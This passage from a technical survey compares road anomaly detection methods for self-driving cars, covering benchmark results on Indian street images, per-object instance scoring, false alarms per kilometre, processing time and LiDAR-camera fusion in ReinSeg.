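| SAFe | 95.8 / 1.5 | 93.8 / 1.7 | 87.4 / 4.4 | 85.8 / 4.8 |
| RbA | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
| UNO | 94.0 / 1.2 | 66.3 / 90.8 | 56.1 / 92.3 | 49.1 / 90.5 |

PixOOD and SAFe do almost as well with German training images as with Indian ones. This is the best evidence that a method can transfer to new roads and new objects at once. It also fits DINOv2's good results in the BRAVO challenge. But the frozen-feature methods and the mask-based methods use different backbones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of freezing the features from the effect of the backbone's pretraining.

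PixOOD's results also show that scores on RoadAnomaly21 are a poor predictor of performance on the road. PixOOD reaches 68.9% AP on RoadAnomaly21, well below the 94.5% of the best RbA version, but it beats RbA by a wide margin on the road surfaces of ISSU when both are trained on Cityscapes.

The mask-based methods' failure shows that a high score on RoadAnomaly21 doesn't guarantee a usable detector in an Indian city, but it doesn't prove that their earlier scores came from fitting the old test sets. RoadAnomaly21 also has roads from all over the world, but its anomalies are larger and its scenes less crowded than ISSU's. The best RoadAnomaly21 scores for EAM and RbA came from versions that also trained on Mapillary images, and that extra training might reduce their drop on ISSU too.

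### A cheaper camera and poor light

With local training, UNO's FPR95 rose from 3.0% on the still images to 89.7% on the dashcam frames, and RbA's rose from 3.9% to 29.4%. Laskar and colleagues attribute this to the dashcam's lower image quality. Differences in lighting and weather don't fully explain the increases. About 24% of the dashcam frames show poor light or bad weather, compared with 13% of the still images, but in clear daylight alone, UNO's FPR95 still rose from 2.8% to 41.8% and RbA's from 3.4% to 23.0%. Different streets and objects may also contribute.

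Poor conditions, which include night, dawn, fog and rain, made some methods much worse even when the camera stayed the same. On the still images, RbA with stand-in outliers had an FPR95 of 3.4% in daylight and 74.4% in poor conditions. Its component F1 fell from 22.1% to 12.3%, but its AP fell only from 79.6% to 75.4%. PixOOD's FPR95 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, and its component F1 fell from 2.3% to 0.7%.

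The training set included 746 images taken in poor conditions, so such images were not new to the networks. The test has only 132 such images, and the published table gives identical results for EAM and UNO, so at least one set of results is probably a misprint.

### Which objects the methods missed

Component F1 on the still images, with local training, varies a great deal with object size:

| Approximate size in pixels | PixOOD | RbA with stand-in outliers | UNO |
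|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 to 16 × 16 | 22.4% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| 16 × 16 to 48 × 48 | 43.6% | 32.7% | 51.1% |
| 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 | 51.2% | 71.4% | 77.8% |
| Larger | 20.3% | 69.9% | 68.3% |

These figures are much higher than the overall ones and aren't comparable with them. In the table, all three methods perform poorly on the smallest objects, even though the test excludes anything under 7 by 7 pixels. PixOOD does better than RbA on small objects but fails to outline very large ones, because it scores small patches and doesn't model whole objects. On the dashcam frames, RbA's score for the smallest group is only 6.5%.

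### One sheep at a time

*OoDIS* labels every object in the SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes images separately. It counts 739 objects in RoadAnomaly21 instead of 262 connected regions, partly because some scenes contain flocks with dozens of sheep. In RoadObstacle21, it counts 557 objects instead of 388 regions. Some of that increase may come from the night and snow images, which *OoDIS* includes and the original main scores leave out.

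A method must submit a separate mask with a confidence value for each object. A mask counts as correct only if its IoU with the true object exceeds a threshold. The benchmark computes average precision over the ranked masks, not over pixels, and averages it over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. The table gives this instance AP, then the AP at the 50% threshold alone, both in percent.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
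|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.7 / 23.6 | 4.8 / 9.0 | 17.2 / 28.4 |
| UGainS | 27.1 / 45.8 | 11.4 / 19.2 | 27.2 / 46.5 |
| SAFe | 32.6 / 51.6 | 17.7 / 26.3 | 41.7 / 66.7 |

UGainS takes its anomaly map from RbA and uses SAM, an earlier version of SAM3, to outline an object at each of several suspicious points. RbA has a pixel AP of 90.9% on RoadAnomaly21, but UGainS has an instance AP of 11.4%.

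Much of this gap comes from what counts as a correct answer. A single mask that exactly covers a flock of 30 sheep would get a perfect pixel score, but it would probably match none of the sheep, because each one fills only a small part of the mask. Small errors in the outline matter too. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side of a crate of 10 by 10 pixels, the IoU is 100/144, or 69%, which fails six of the ten thresholds. The same error around a crate of 100 by 100 pixels gives an IoU of 96%, which passes all ten.

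Each object also counts equally, whatever its size, and the small ones are the hardest. For objects under 1,000 pixels, UGainS has an instance AP of 8.5% and Mask2Anomaly 1.3%. Between 1,000 and 10,000 pixels, their scores are 34.4% and 30.3%.

The low scores therefore don't mean that a car would overlook most of these objects. It could brake for a flock of sheep without telling the individual animals apart. In a related test with bounding boxes, UGainS had an average recall of 41%, and *OoDIS* concludes from this that methods overlook most objects. But that average includes overlap thresholds up to 95%, at which an object with a loose box counts as missed.

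### Thresholds and false alarms on the road

Of ISSU's measures, recall at a false positive rate of 5% comes closest to testing a threshold set in advance. On the still images, UNO found 96.9% of the anomalous pixels at this rate when trained on local data and 79.1% when trained on Cityscapes. On the dashcam frames, it found 84.8% and 70.3% respectively. However, the threshold for these figures was still chosen to give exactly 5% on the test images. A threshold set on German streets could produce a very different false positive rate in India.

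Even a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a planner that brakes for every flagged pixel. The number of false alarms per kilometre of ordinary driving would be more useful, but none of these benchmarks measures it. Nearly all their images contain an unknown object. Even ISSU's video clips start and end with one in view, while a real car may drive for hours without encountering any.

On RoadObstacle21, maximised entropy produced 158 false regions in 327 images, or about one for every two images. A car at 50 km/h takes 72 seconds to drive a kilometre, so at ten images per second and the same error rate, it would produce roughly 350 false regions per kilometre. The number of separate alarms would be much lower, because many of these regions would be the same patch of road in successive frames and the benchmark's images were chosen partly for their difficult surfaces. But even a few false emergency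 stops per kilometre would be unacceptable.

### From minutes to milliseconds

In Chan and colleagues' 2021 timings, methods took about 1 to 64 seconds per image. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 900 metres in 64 seconds. *LARAD* reports 0.073 seconds for its own method, or about a metre of driving, and 0.183 seconds for RbA. These times come from different graphics cards, and LARAD has not yet been adapted to the smaller computers used in vehicles.

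A more accurate method can still be slow. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which the car would travel 107 metres. SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, the SAM3 steps raised SAFe's AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also its FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. The faster version without SAM3 might therefore suit a car better when the main concern is missing an object.

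### Adding depth

A camera image doesn't directly show whether something sticks up from the road. Video can help because an object that appears in several frames is less likely to be noise, but a video network improved Rai and colleagues' results on only one of three datasets. Stereo cameras can measure height, as in Pinggera and colleagues' method. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark.

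Chan and colleagues tested their camera methods on a dataset made for finding small obstacles with the help of LiDAR. SynBoost did best, but it still missed 1,100 of the 1,203 objects. The test is unusually severe because the dataset's makers deliberately chose conditions that are hard for cameras, such as dim light, but it shows what a camera-only system may miss when light is poor.

A simple way to find objects with LiDAR is to remove the ground from the measured points and treat any remaining cluster as an object. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) notes that this approach depends heavily on the chosen settings and misses many smaller objects. STU is a dataset of real unknown objects recorded with LiDAR and eight cameras, and none of its test objects appear in the training data. *DriveOSS*, a newer LiDAR dataset, labels both known classes and anomalies. It counts anything outside the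 known classes as an anomaly if it lies on or right beside the drivable surface.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, tested a combination of LiDAR and cameras on STU. Their method builds on LIDO, which scores each LiDAR point by comparing its features with those of known classes. ReinSeg divides the area around the car into squares 25 cm wide. For each square that contains LiDAR points, it searches all eight camera images for relevant information and uses it to adjust the points' features. The adjustment has a strict limit:

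$$\|\Delta f\| \le 0.1\,\|f\|$$

Here $f$ is the list of features for a point and $\Delta f$ is the change. LIDO's unchanged formula then computes the anomaly score. Without the limit, AP fell from 35.7% to 18.4% and FPR95 rose from 10.6% to 77.8%.

| Method on STU | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.4% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble | 2.7% | 29.7% |
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to STU | 30.0% | 12.9% |
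| ReinSeg's adjustment without images | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |

Dropout and the ensemble used the same LiDAR network, MinkNet, and the ensemble also beat dropout on a second network. All these APs are lower than those for photographs, but only 0.045% of the points are anomalous, so random guessing would score an AP of 0.045%.

The camera images account for only about a third of ReinSeg's improvement over LIDO. The rest comes from adapting LIDO to STU's training data and from training the adjustment, which helps even without images. This may be why ReinSeg still works well when cameras fail. With all eight images blacked out, its AP was still at least six points above LIDO's.

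ReinSeg processes 21.8 scans per second on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for driving. Zhang and colleagues report that, at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points, ReinSeg flags 20.55 million normal points as anomalous over 1,960 scans, compared with 67.54 million for LIDO. ReinSeg's total is about 10,500 false alarms per scan, or roughly 250 for every anomalous point it finds.
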